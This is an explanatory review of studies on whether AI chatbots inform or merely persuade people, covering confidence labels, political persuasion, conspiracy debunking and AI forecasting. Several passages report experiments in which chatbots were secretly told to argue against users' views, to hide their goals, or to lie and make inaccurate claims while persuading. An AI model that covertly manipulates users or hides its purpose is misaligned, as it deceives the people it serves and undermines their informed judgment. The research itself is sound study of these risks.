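Developers often show an AI's confidence or sources to help readers judge its answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested such factuality indicators on 5,151 American AI users in June 2025. Each participant saw a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. Half of the answers were wrong, and the wrong medical answer gave a dangerous starting dose, five times too high.

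People rated correct answers as only slightly more accurate than incorrect ones, at 3.78 versus 3.63 on a five-point scale. Confidence labels affected ratings about as much as correctness did. Answers marked as high-confidence scored 3.77, and those marked as low-confidence scored 3.62.

The researchers assigned confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right, so they did not test an indicator that tracks correctness. But the two effects appeared to be independent, so the effect of such an indicator can be estimated roughly. If every correct answer were labelled high-confidence and every wrong answer low-confidence, the gap in perceived accuracy would grow from 0.15 points to about 0.30. People would still rate wrong answers as fairly accurate.

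Part of the problem is that people interpret an AI's stated confidence differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean how much of the answer was right. One thought high confidence meant that the AI had already double-checked its answer, so there was no need to check it again.

People reacted strongly when the researchers revealed whether the answer was correct. Among those who had seen a confidence indicator, trust in the chatbot fell by 1.42 points if it had been wrong and rose by 0.45 if it had been right. They cared about accuracy but could not judge it from the answer. Outside an experiment, nobody tells people afterwards whether an answer was correct, so they have few chances to learn which chatbots to trust.

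Giving people evidence to check seems more promising than giving them a confidence score. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) asked people to verify AI-generated answers with one of three aids: the full source document, a tool that retrieved relevant passages, or an LLM's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. With the passages, people worked faster than with the full document and were about as accurate. The LLM's explanation was also quick to use, but people relied on it too much and made more mistakes, especially when the answers were long. Jain and colleagues' raters also relied too much on AI verdicts, and did better with search results and evidence.

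In earlier research, participants opened the links beside an AI's answer only 22% to 28% of the time. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, made checking easier by putting two source documents in the same window as the AI's verdict. Their 208 participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research. Most named the documents as their most useful source of information, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants used the documents less when the AI also gave a written explanation, but went back to them if the explanation seemed poor.

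Information that people find useful does not always improve their decisions. Participants who trusted the AI less tended to rely on the documents, and those who trusted it more on its explanations. The people most likely to accept a wrong verdict may therefore check it least, which could limit the benefit.

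## Do conversations with AI inform people or merely persuade them?

A conversation with a chatbot can answer objections and present more evidence, so it can teach or mislead people more than a fact-check, which gives a verdict on one claim. People who research political questions with a chatbot learn about as much as people who search the web, and people who discuss a conspiracy theory with one often become less sure of it, mainly because of the facts it presents. But facts are just as persuasive when a chatbot argues for one side of a political question, and chatbots told to use more facts have got more of them wrong.

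### What the comparison with search shows

In the main AISI trial, 1,147 people rated 16 statements, half of them true, about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. They researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), then rated all 16 statements again. The other two topics showed how much their ratings would have changed without research.

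Research widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The chatbot group gained only 0.02 more than the search group, but the 95% interval ran from −0.09 to 0.13. The real difference could therefore be as much as a third of the total gain in favour of search, or half of it in favour of chatbots. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of less than 0.05 in either direction would not matter. To show that the tools were equivalent, the whole interval had to fit inside that range, but it was more than twice as wide. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* is therefore a somewhat stronger title than the evidence supports, because the trial only detected no difference.

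Even if the groups' results were exactly equal, they would not show how each group would do when its tool was wrong. The comparison is also becoming dated, because the chatbots in the trial did not search the web as newer ones do, and search engines now offer AI summaries.

Looking into a topic changed people's opinions as well as their knowledge. Their views on it moved in a progressive direction by 0.23 on a similar scale, and the shift was much the same with an ordinary web search as with a chatbot. A change of political opinion therefore doesn't prove that a chatbot has manipulated anyone.

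In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o either to support users' existing beliefs or to argue for a particular view. Neither instruction made a detectable difference. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that worries about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". But the persuasive version argued for a view chosen at random, so opposite effects on different users could have cancelled out in the average. Experiments that measure movement towards the view the chatbot argued for have found large effects.

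### BallotBot and the voter guide

*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested a chatbot with a much narrower purpose, answering questions from California's official voter guide, which prints arguments for and against each ballot measure. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o-mini. In October 2024 the researchers gave 1,463 California voters either the chatbot or a digital copy of the guide, and paid them for each correct answer to five questions about one measure. Two were basic questions answered in the guide's first page or two, and the other three required information from further in.

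| | Voter guide | BallotBot |
|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Seconds per basic question | 52.6 | 58.1 |
| Seconds per in-depth question | 67.6 | 60.7 |
| Overconfidence on in-depth questions | 24.8% | 11.2% |

BallotBot improved accuracy on in-depth questions, whose answers were hard to find in the guide, but made no real difference to accuracy when the answer was near the top. The fall in overconfidence may mostly be a result of this improvement. Ash and colleagues counted people as overconfident when they were very sure of a wrong answer, so anything that reduces wrong answers will tend to reduce overconfidence too. Errors on the in-depth questions fell by 56% and overconfidence by 55%, while average confidence hardly changed. People who still got an answer wrong were probably about as sure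 of it as before.

The quiz was also open-book, and about 35% of the messages to BallotBot were quiz questions that people had pasted in, so much of the gain came from finding answers faster and more reliably. That is useful to someone filling in a ballot, but it isn't the same as learning, and the two groups scored equally a week later when they had neither tool. People with BallotBot seemed more curious, since they spent 80% longer looking into questions of their own, although they were no more likely to say they had found the answer.

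BallotBot had no detectable effect on how people voted. But only 218 to 262 voters reported their vote on each measure, so the experiment could easily have missed a shift of several percentage points.

### Why debunking conversations work

The best-known evidence that an AI conversation can correct a firmly held belief comes from the 2024 experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and an LLM then argued against the theory. Belief fell by 0.79 standard deviations in one experiment and 1.15 in the other; psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. The effect was about the same two months later.

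The experiments did not show why it worked. Participants might have responded to the evidence, deferred to a machine that seemed neutral, or warmed to a patient listener. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed these possible causes one at a time in two further experiments with 2,193 Americans, who rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after.

| Version | Experiment | Average fall in belief |
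|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| LLM instructed to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| LLM's replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | 1 | 9.1 |
| LLM instructed to use no evidence or reasoned argument | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the participant | 2 | 11.8 |
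| Conversation about something else | 2 | 1.4 |

Only removing the facts made the LLM clearly less persuasive, which suggests that sympathy and a bare verdict from an AI have little effect on their own. In that version, the LLM made 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the others. It still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking a 9/11 sceptic to think about the victims.

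A single tailored message, with no back-and-forth, kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, though the uncertainty range is 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for tools that cannot hold a conversation, such as crowd notes, but those notes respond to the post rather than to each reader's reasons for believing it.

The effect also didn't depend much on what people thought of the source. It was larger among those who trusted AI, but even people with fairly low trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than the comparison group. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, got similar results when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that being seen as an AI, if anything, made the chatbot less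 effective. The source still matters when politics is involved. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to correct misconceptions about economics when people saw it as politically biased.

All this favours the accuracy view over the trust view, but the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half of the whole effect, so trust or rapport may make a smaller contribution. The design also makes it plausible that the facts must fit the person's own reasons, but Costello and colleagues did not test the same facts with and without tailoring, and nobody has isolated that effect. Most people also did not abandon their theory. In the second experiment, average belief after the standard conversation was still 65.9 out of 100, and 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended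 on the "false" side.

### Facts on the wrong side

The fact that people respond to facts does not show that they can recognise the truth. In the debunking experiments, the researchers assigned the LLM to the side with the better evidence. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had LLMs argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie, LLMs arguing against the theories were not consistently more persuasive. More encouragingly, debunking produced more of the very large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the increase in conspiracy belief.

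Most political arguments don't have such an obvious right side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 LLMs. The researchers told each LLM to win the participant over to a particular position and compared eight strategies, including storytelling and appeals to the participant's moral values. Telling the LLM to provide facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for an LLM told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

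Many of the additional claims were wrong. Across all the conversations, 81% of claims were accurate, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate only 62% of the time under the information prompt and 78% under the others. An LLM did most of the checking, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. That version of GPT-4o also made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. At 25 claims and 62% accuracy, a participant would receive about 15 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, compared with about 8 and 2 at 10 claims and 78% accuracy. The information prompt therefore roughly doubled the number of accurate claims and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones.

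The false claims seem to have been a by-product of how many claims the LLMs made, not the reason the LLMs were persuasive. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. Across all the conditions they tested, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. Worryingly, this also suggests that a false claim was about as persuasive as a true one.

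The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* describes the trade-off as a general tendency for more persuasive models to give less accurate information. But when Hackenburg and colleagues gave a set of open models the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate successful conversations also made them about 5 points more accurate and no less persuasive. Developers can probably avoid the trade-off if they measure accuracy as well as persuasion; otherwise, they may not notice that they are making it worse.

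Later work confirms how much volume matters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered in under a second. When the researchers held it to human speed and length, its advantage disappeared, and it tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

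This doesn't necessarily contradict the conspiracy experiments, where halving the length of the replies did not make them less effective. Even the shortened replies averaged nearly 200 words, about four times the length of the debaters' messages. The tasks also differ. A person who doubts the moon landings because the flag seemed to wave may need only one good fact about the flag, but no single fact settles what the minimum wage should be.

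Changing people's attitudes does not always lead them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that prompts emphasising information were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign a petition. Persuasion also depends on people taking part in the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that a single open conversation had ten times the effect of eight weeks of subtle persuasion during ordinary chatbot use.

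### How true facts can mislead

A chatbot could make only true claims and still leave people with a false belief, by choosing which facts to mention. Suppose ten equally strong facts bear on whether a new bridge will pay for itself, and four suggest that it will while six suggest that it won't. A listener starts at even odds, doubles them for each favourable fact and halves them for each unfavourable one. After hearing all ten facts, the listener would think the bridge had a 20% chance of paying for itself. After hearing only the four favourable ones, they would put the chance at about 94%.

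| What the listener hears | Odds that the bridge pays for itself | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 16 to 64 | 20% |
| The four favourable facts | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The four favourable facts and two invented ones | 64 to 1 | 98% |

Most of the damage comes from leaving out the six unfavourable facts. The two made-up claims add little to it, because the listener is already nearly certain. A fact-checker who checked the four true claims would find no errors.

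Persuasion by facts therefore favours the truth only if the facts are true and the selection is fair. The accuracy figures for persuasive LLMs measure whether the facts are true but not whether the selection is fair, so they understate how misleading a one-sided conversation can be. BallotBot was partly protected against this because its source gave both sides. Debunking conversations are one-sided by design, which does little harm if the evidence for the conspiracy theory is as poor as it is for a faked moon landing. It would do more harm if the official account were poorly supported, and some conspiracies have turned out to be real.

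### Telling people what the chatbot is for

Someone who knows that the chatbot is promoting the bridge can guess that it has left something out. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether such knowledge makes a difference in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026). In July 2026, they had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that used the information prompt from the 2025 study to argue for it. A third of the participants saw no label, a third saw a prominent notice that the content was AI-generated, and the rest saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it had to argue for and an order to hide its goal.

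Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no label, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 when the instructions were shown. The AI label probably made little difference because at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, but not what the AI is trying to achieve.

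People who saw the instructions argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and supported stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured agreement but did not test knowledge, so we don't know whether these people judged the policy better. Discounting a one-sided case is sensible, but seeing the instructions may have made people as wary of its good arguments as of its bad ones. If so, the warning would resemble the hypothetical Tool A, which lowered belief in true and false claims alike.

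A warning did little in the conspiracy experiments, reducing the effect from 10.9 points to 9.1, a difference that could easily be chance. One possible reason is that the warning was milder. It said only that the AI would try to change people's minds, while participants in the campaign experiment learned that the chatbot had orders to conceal its purpose, which few people like to discover. Another is that the AI in the conspiracy experiments answered participants' own reasons with evidence, such as the rod that held up the Apollo flag, and knowing the AI's motive doesn't make that evidence easier to dismiss. These explanations are guesses, because the chatbots, countries and topics also differed.

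### Measuring the difference

An average change in opinion cannot distinguish informing from persuading, because both produce one. Where a claim is plainly true or false, researchers can have the same chatbot argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, then calculate:

sensitivity to truth = shift towards the chatbot's side when it is right − shift towards its side when it is wrong

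Suppose one chatbot moves people 12 points whichever side it argues, while another moves them 12 points towards true claims and 4 towards false ones. The first is more persuasive, with an average effect of 12 points against 8, but its sensitivity score is 0 and the second's is 8. The first chatbot informs people only if someone makes sure it argues for the truth. The LLMs that argued for and against conspiracy theories were closer to the first chatbot.

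On a question such as rent control, where people can disagree without either side being wrong, researchers could instead test whether participants afterwards know the facts that support the chatbot's side and those that count against it. Participants should do better on both sets if they learned about the issue, but only on the supporting facts if they heard a one-sided case. The AISI trials came close to this by testing participants on true and false statements from a range of political sources, but their chatbots mostly had no side to argue for. The large persuasion experiments assigned the chatbot a side and then measured only whether people agreed with it.

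Developers could run an easier check on any chatbot by showing some users its instructions and measuring how much less it influences them. Doing this halved the campaign chatbot's influence. A large drop does not prove that the arguments were bad, but it does mean that much of their force depended on people not knowing what the chatbot had been told to do.

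## Do the gains last without the tool and outside the laboratory?

When an AI corrects a person's belief, the correction can last for weeks or months. But two experiments that tested whether people also became better at judging new claims found no lasting improvement. In everyday use, people seldom discuss politics with chatbots, which limits how much chatbots can teach or mislead them.

### Four weeks with a chatbot

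The 67-person experiment that MIT News describes comes from *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). Participants completed three sessions, two weeks apart, and each session followed the same order:

1. They judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake, on their own.
2. They discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web, and judged them again.
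3. They judged four new items on their own.

The chatbot argued with people who were wrong and reassured those who were right. The researchers had tested it on 55 items and dropped the six it got wrong, so participants had little reason to doubt it.

Accuracy was 21.3 percentage points higher, on average, in the second step than in the first. In the third step, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Over those four weeks, third-step accuracy fell by about 26 points on fake items and barely changed on real news.

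The first step is a better test of lasting skill, because by then people had gone two weeks without the chatbot. Their accuracy on it was 6.8 points lower in week four than at the start, with a 95% interval from a 15.3-point loss to a 1.7-point gain. This is fairly good evidence that the conversations taught people little, but it doesn't show whether they did lasting harm.

Rani and colleagues suggest that the steeper fall in the third step came partly from tiredness or short-term dependence on the chatbot. They had no control group, so they cannot tell how people would have done after four weeks of judging headlines without AI. People may have become bored, or the last fakes may have been harder to spot. The sample was also small, with 67 people judging two new fakes each, so a 26-point fall means about 35 more mistakes out of 134 judgments. The researchers had recruited 105 people, but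 more than a third dropped out or failed attention checks.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), an experiment with a control group, found a similar short-term effect in arithmetic. Some of the 354 participants could use GPT-5, which had been given the answers, for 12 fraction problems. The researchers then removed it without warning. On three further problems, these participants did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone throughout. They had also had less practice, so they may have missed a chance to improve rather than lost an existing skill.

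### Does it help if the chatbot asks questions?

Rani and colleagues used an LLM to sort the conversations by 21 styles of response. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, such as which details the person could verify, people tended to do better on new fakes afterwards (a correlation of 0.29), though slightly worse while the chatbot was helping. When it asked how confident they were, they tended to do worse afterwards (−0.42). When it gave the answer at the start, they tended to be less accurate in the first step (−0.31).

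These correlations don't show that chatbots should ask more and tell less, because the causation could easily run the other way. The chatbot received each person's first judgement before the conversation began and had instructions to correct mistakes, so it may have given the answer mostly to people who were already struggling. Some of the correlations may also be due to chance. With 21 styles and three outcomes, there were up to 63 correlations, of which about three would look significant by chance, and the paper discusses nine that did.

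*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. The false claims paired real photographs with misleading captions. One group worked through each claim with a chatbot that asked a question at every step and gave its verdict only at the end. Other groups saw a written explanation, links to sources or no correction. A week later, participants judged claims without help, including some new ones.

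Immediately after the conversation, the chatbot group was about 0.07 points more accurate than the control group on a five-point scale. Over the following week, its accuracy fell by 0.10 points relative to the control group, a drop that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.09). The groups that saw links or a written explanation hardly changed.

The simplest reading is that the chatbot's small gain disappeared within a week. Jaidka and colleagues suspect that the chatbot may have done some harm, partly because the decline in India also appeared on claims it had never discussed. But losing 0.10 points after gaining 0.07 would leave the chatbot group only 0.03 points behind people who got no correction, which is far too little to count as damage. The other groups had less to lose, because neither links nor explanations had significantly improved accuracy. In a separate test on later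 claims, the estimated effect was negative in India and positive in the United States, and neither result was significant.

One conversation full of questions therefore does not seem to be enough. Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that demonstrates the whole checking procedure once, then leaves more of the steps to the user with each new claim. A programme closer to ordinary teaching has worked in Nigeria. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that students who attended a six-week after-school programme with ChatGPT did significantly better on a pen-and-paper test than students who had not. However, teachers guided the sessions and the programme added 18 hours of study, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the chatbot.

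### Corrected beliefs and transferable skills

All of this is consistent with the finding that conspiracy beliefs were still weaker two months after a conversation with an AI. A person can keep a corrected belief just by remembering the evidence or the verdict, but judging a new claim requires a method and the habit of using it. Someone who has learned why the Apollo flag seemed to wave may still believe a miscaptioned photograph the next day.

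Even corrected beliefs vary in how long they last. Jaidka and colleagues cite fact-checks in four countries whose effects were still detectable after two weeks, and others on COVID-19 whose effects vanished within weeks. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested AI-written warnings that told US voters about rumours in advance. The warnings reduced belief in the rumours, which is the more relevant result here. They also raised confidence in elections, but that gain had shrunk by the second survey.

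Repetition may help people learn to detect misinformation. In South Africa, people who received human-written fact-checks over WhatsApp every two weeks for six months became better at it, according to J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa*. The program involved no AI and lasted much longer than a single chat.

### Does lost skill matter if the tool is always at hand?

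In the study by Rani and colleagues, people using the chatbot were only about 3 points less accurate in week four than in the first session, although their accuracy without it fell more. If they could consult an equally accurate chatbot about every claim, their unaided performance would hardly matter, just as being slow at long division hardly matters to people who carry a calculator.

But people have to decide to consult a chatbot, and they see far more claims than they ask about. Suppose someone meets 100 doubtful claims in a week, judges 75% of them correctly alone and would judge 95% correctly with a chatbot. If they ask about five, they get one more right. A fall of just over one percentage point in their accuracy on the other 95 claims would cancel that gain.

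People also need some skill to notice when the tool is wrong. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports a large experiment in which adding links and citations made people trust AI search results more, even when the citations were incorrect or invented. To discover the problem, a reader has to open the link and know what to look for. If fewer people practise checking claims, fewer will be able to write the notes and fact-checks that AI tools draw on.

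The calculator comparison best fits a tool that checks everything automatically and is nearly always right, such as the notes Forethought imagines on all online content. It fits today's chatbots much less well, because they help only when someone thinks to ask.

### How often everyday use offers an opening

Most persuasion experiments pay people to discuss a subject the researchers choose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose assistant and paid people to have at least ten conversations a week with it on subjects of their own choice. After four weeks of getting used to it, 3,160 registered voters entered the experiment in August 2026. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone) whenever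 it could do so naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and 632 of them had one conversation at the end in which the assistant openly tried to persuade them about basic income.

| | Eight weeks of quiet argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point (not significant) | 21 percentage points |

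Basic income came up less often than the researchers had expected, even though they chose it because it relates to jobs and money. After five weeks, only a third of the quiet-argument group had encountered it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's version of the assistant, but 40% of the group still never saw it mentioned.

Rarity was only part of the explanation. Even among people whom the assistant did reach, the estimated effect was about 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The quiet version typically wrote 54 words about basic income, and the open one wrote 212. The assistant could persuade people when they stayed on a subject. In a side experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a version that favoured it, and opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three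 weeks later.

People in the quiet campaign group were also slightly more likely to find the assistant biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

People seldom raise politics with chatbots, which limits the benefits as well as the harms. Even a chatbot that gives excellent answers cannot inform people about a ballot measure they never mention. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in late September 2026, elections and voting made up about 0.5% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Politics, public policy and social issues together accounted for about 5.75%. Survey responses about future use also suggest that it will be modest. In May, 15% of US respondents expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, while 68% expected to use news articles, according to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*.

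Someone who asks whether a rumour is true gets a full answer, which makes fact-checking more like the open conversation than a passing remark. The weak effect of passing remarks should therefore not count against it. Everyday benefits are likely to be large for a few people and absent for most, and Velez and colleagues expect those who raise politics to be the most politically engaged already. The setting also matters, since on X a doubtful post is already on the screen when people ask Grok about it.

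### Trials that give people access for weeks

Velez and colleagues measured opinions, so their experiment cannot show whether weeks with a chatbot leave people better informed. Other long or large trials have not measured this either. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people talked to ChatGPT every day for 28 days, but the study examined whom they turned to for comfort. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), 10,922 readers of a news site who got AI answers to their searches read about 14% more words than 26,639 readers who did not. The experiment recorded what they read but did not measure what they knew afterwards.

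A trial in Benin should come closer. Eke and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbots as a Source of Political Information*, planned to recruit about 3,000 university students around the presential election of 12 April 2026 and split them equally into three groups. One group gets no chatbot, another gets a general-purpose chatbot on WhatsApp, and the third gets the same chatbot plus Vera, a service that answers questions by consulting fact-checking sites. The researchers pay for the AI, and students can use it as much or as little as they like from 2 April to 15 May. The outcomes include scores on a current-affairs quiz, beliefs about political issues, voting and trust in institutions.

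This design can show how much access helps people who may ignore the tool, and whether a specialised fact-checker adds anything to a general chatbot. It also tests AI where searching the web is expensive and awkward, so the benefit could be larger than in Britain, where chatbots did no better than a search engine. The trial is registered to run until June 2027, and no results appear to be public yet. A University of Virginia project, *Testing Digital Interventions to Strengthen Electoral Trust* (2026), also used WhatsApp, around Brazil's October elections, but it offered brief conversations to people who distrust electoral institutions and aimed to change their trust and conspiracy beliefs.

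Even the Benin trial could miss a useful effect. By a standard calculation, a trial with groups of 1,000 can reliably detect an average difference of about 0.125 standard deviations. If only a third of the students asked the chatbot about politics, its effect on them would have to be about 0.375 standard deviations to be reliably detected, roughly as large as the effect of the open conversation about basic income. Paid quizzes encourage students to use the tools, which makes an effect easier to find but the trial less like everyday life. It is also unclear from the public registration whether students may consult the chatbots during the final quiz. If they may, they might score higher only because they looked up the answers.

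## Does accurate AI forecasting make people better forecasters?

Forecasting is a good test of whether AI helps people reason, because nobody can look up the answer to a question like what next month's inflation rate will be. The best AI systems now predict short-term events about as accurately as the best human forecasters. In the largest experiment with ordinary people, those who consulted a capable AI made better forecasts. Nobody seems to have tested whether people still forecast better without the AI afterwards. There is also very little evidence on whether published AI forecasts change what the public believes or what officials decide.

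### Why averaging forecasts helps

Suppose two people forecast whether the mayor will win an election. One gives her a 60% chance, the other gives her 90%, and she wins. Their Brier scores (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better) are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The mean of their forecasts, 75%, scores 0.0625. The person who said 90% did better than that, but nobody knew beforehand which of the two to trust.

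This was not luck. For any set of forecasts of a yes-or-no question,

score of the mean forecast = average score − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Both forecasts here are 0.15 from the mean, so the spread is 0.0225, and 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625. If both people had said 75%, there would have been no spread and nothing to gain from averaging.

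The same formula shows what can go wrong when everyone consults the same AI. Suppose both people drop their own forecasts and adopt the AI's.

| What the two people do | Average individual score | Score of their mean forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast alone (60% and 90%) | 0.085 | 0.0625 |
| Adopt an AI forecast of 75% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Adopt an AI forecast of 60% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Adopt an AI forecast of 90% | 0.01 | 0.01 |

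With an AI forecast of 75%, the individuals improve on average but the group does not, because the AI has removed the disagreement that made averaging useful. Scoring only the individuals would make this look like a success. People do seem to converge like this. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experiment with 30 decision tasks, talking to an AI made people's choices more alike, although 82.3% of surveyed experts had predicted otherwise.

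Asking several AI models helps less than one might expect. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

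independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2, and a hundred would be worth only 1.3. By the same formula, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) puts ten copies of one model at about 1.4. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1.

Spiro's figure probably overstates how much the models have in common. When an event with a 10% chance happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong by the same amount, even if they share no bias. The models are also old and could not search for news.

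Newer models with access to news still make similar forecasts. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tested five of them on 113 questions. The researchers, who work for the AI forecasting company Mantic, scored 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, and the best one used four different models. On their scale, answering 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was the third most accurate model on its own. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could replace the other. The exact gains are uncertain because the researchers picked the best combination and scored it on the same small set of questions.

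### How accurate AI forecasters are now

Each season, according to its *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus compares the combined forecasts of ten professional forecasters with those of the ten AI bots that scored best on other questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Typical questions are how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file for a stock market listing by a certain date.

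On a yes-or-no question, a team's lead is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability it gave the actual outcome to the probability the other team gave it. A lead of 20 points is like saying 70% when the other team says 57%, and a lead of 0.26 points is like saying 70% when the other team says 69.8%.

| Tournament | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
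| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest figure, from Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, has a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The large human lead of a year earlier has gone, though this result doesn't prove that the teams are equal. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual forecasters were still people. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, so averaging did not make up for adding many weaker forecasters.

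People and bots also compete directly in the Metaculus Cup. In summer 2025, one of Metaculus' own bots came 37th, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the company Preseen came third, according to the blogger Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. AI systems then took the top two places in the summer contest, which ended in September, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). No AI had won before. Each Cup has only about fifty questions, so luck affects the exact order.

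The third comparison is ForecastBench, which measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median on "market" questions. These come from forecasting sites and prediction markets (where people bet on events, so prices work as probabilities). Other questions come from data series such as share prices, where AI systems have an advantage because they can look up a lot of history.

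The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it has to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and it warns that this estimate becomes less reliable with time. It also cautions that rankings may change as more questions are resolved, and that the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* goes further, and some of its objections are strong, although the company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their answers, but those in the 2024 group worked mostly alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Randomised research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. The company also objects that many of the questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike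 the ones its clients ask.

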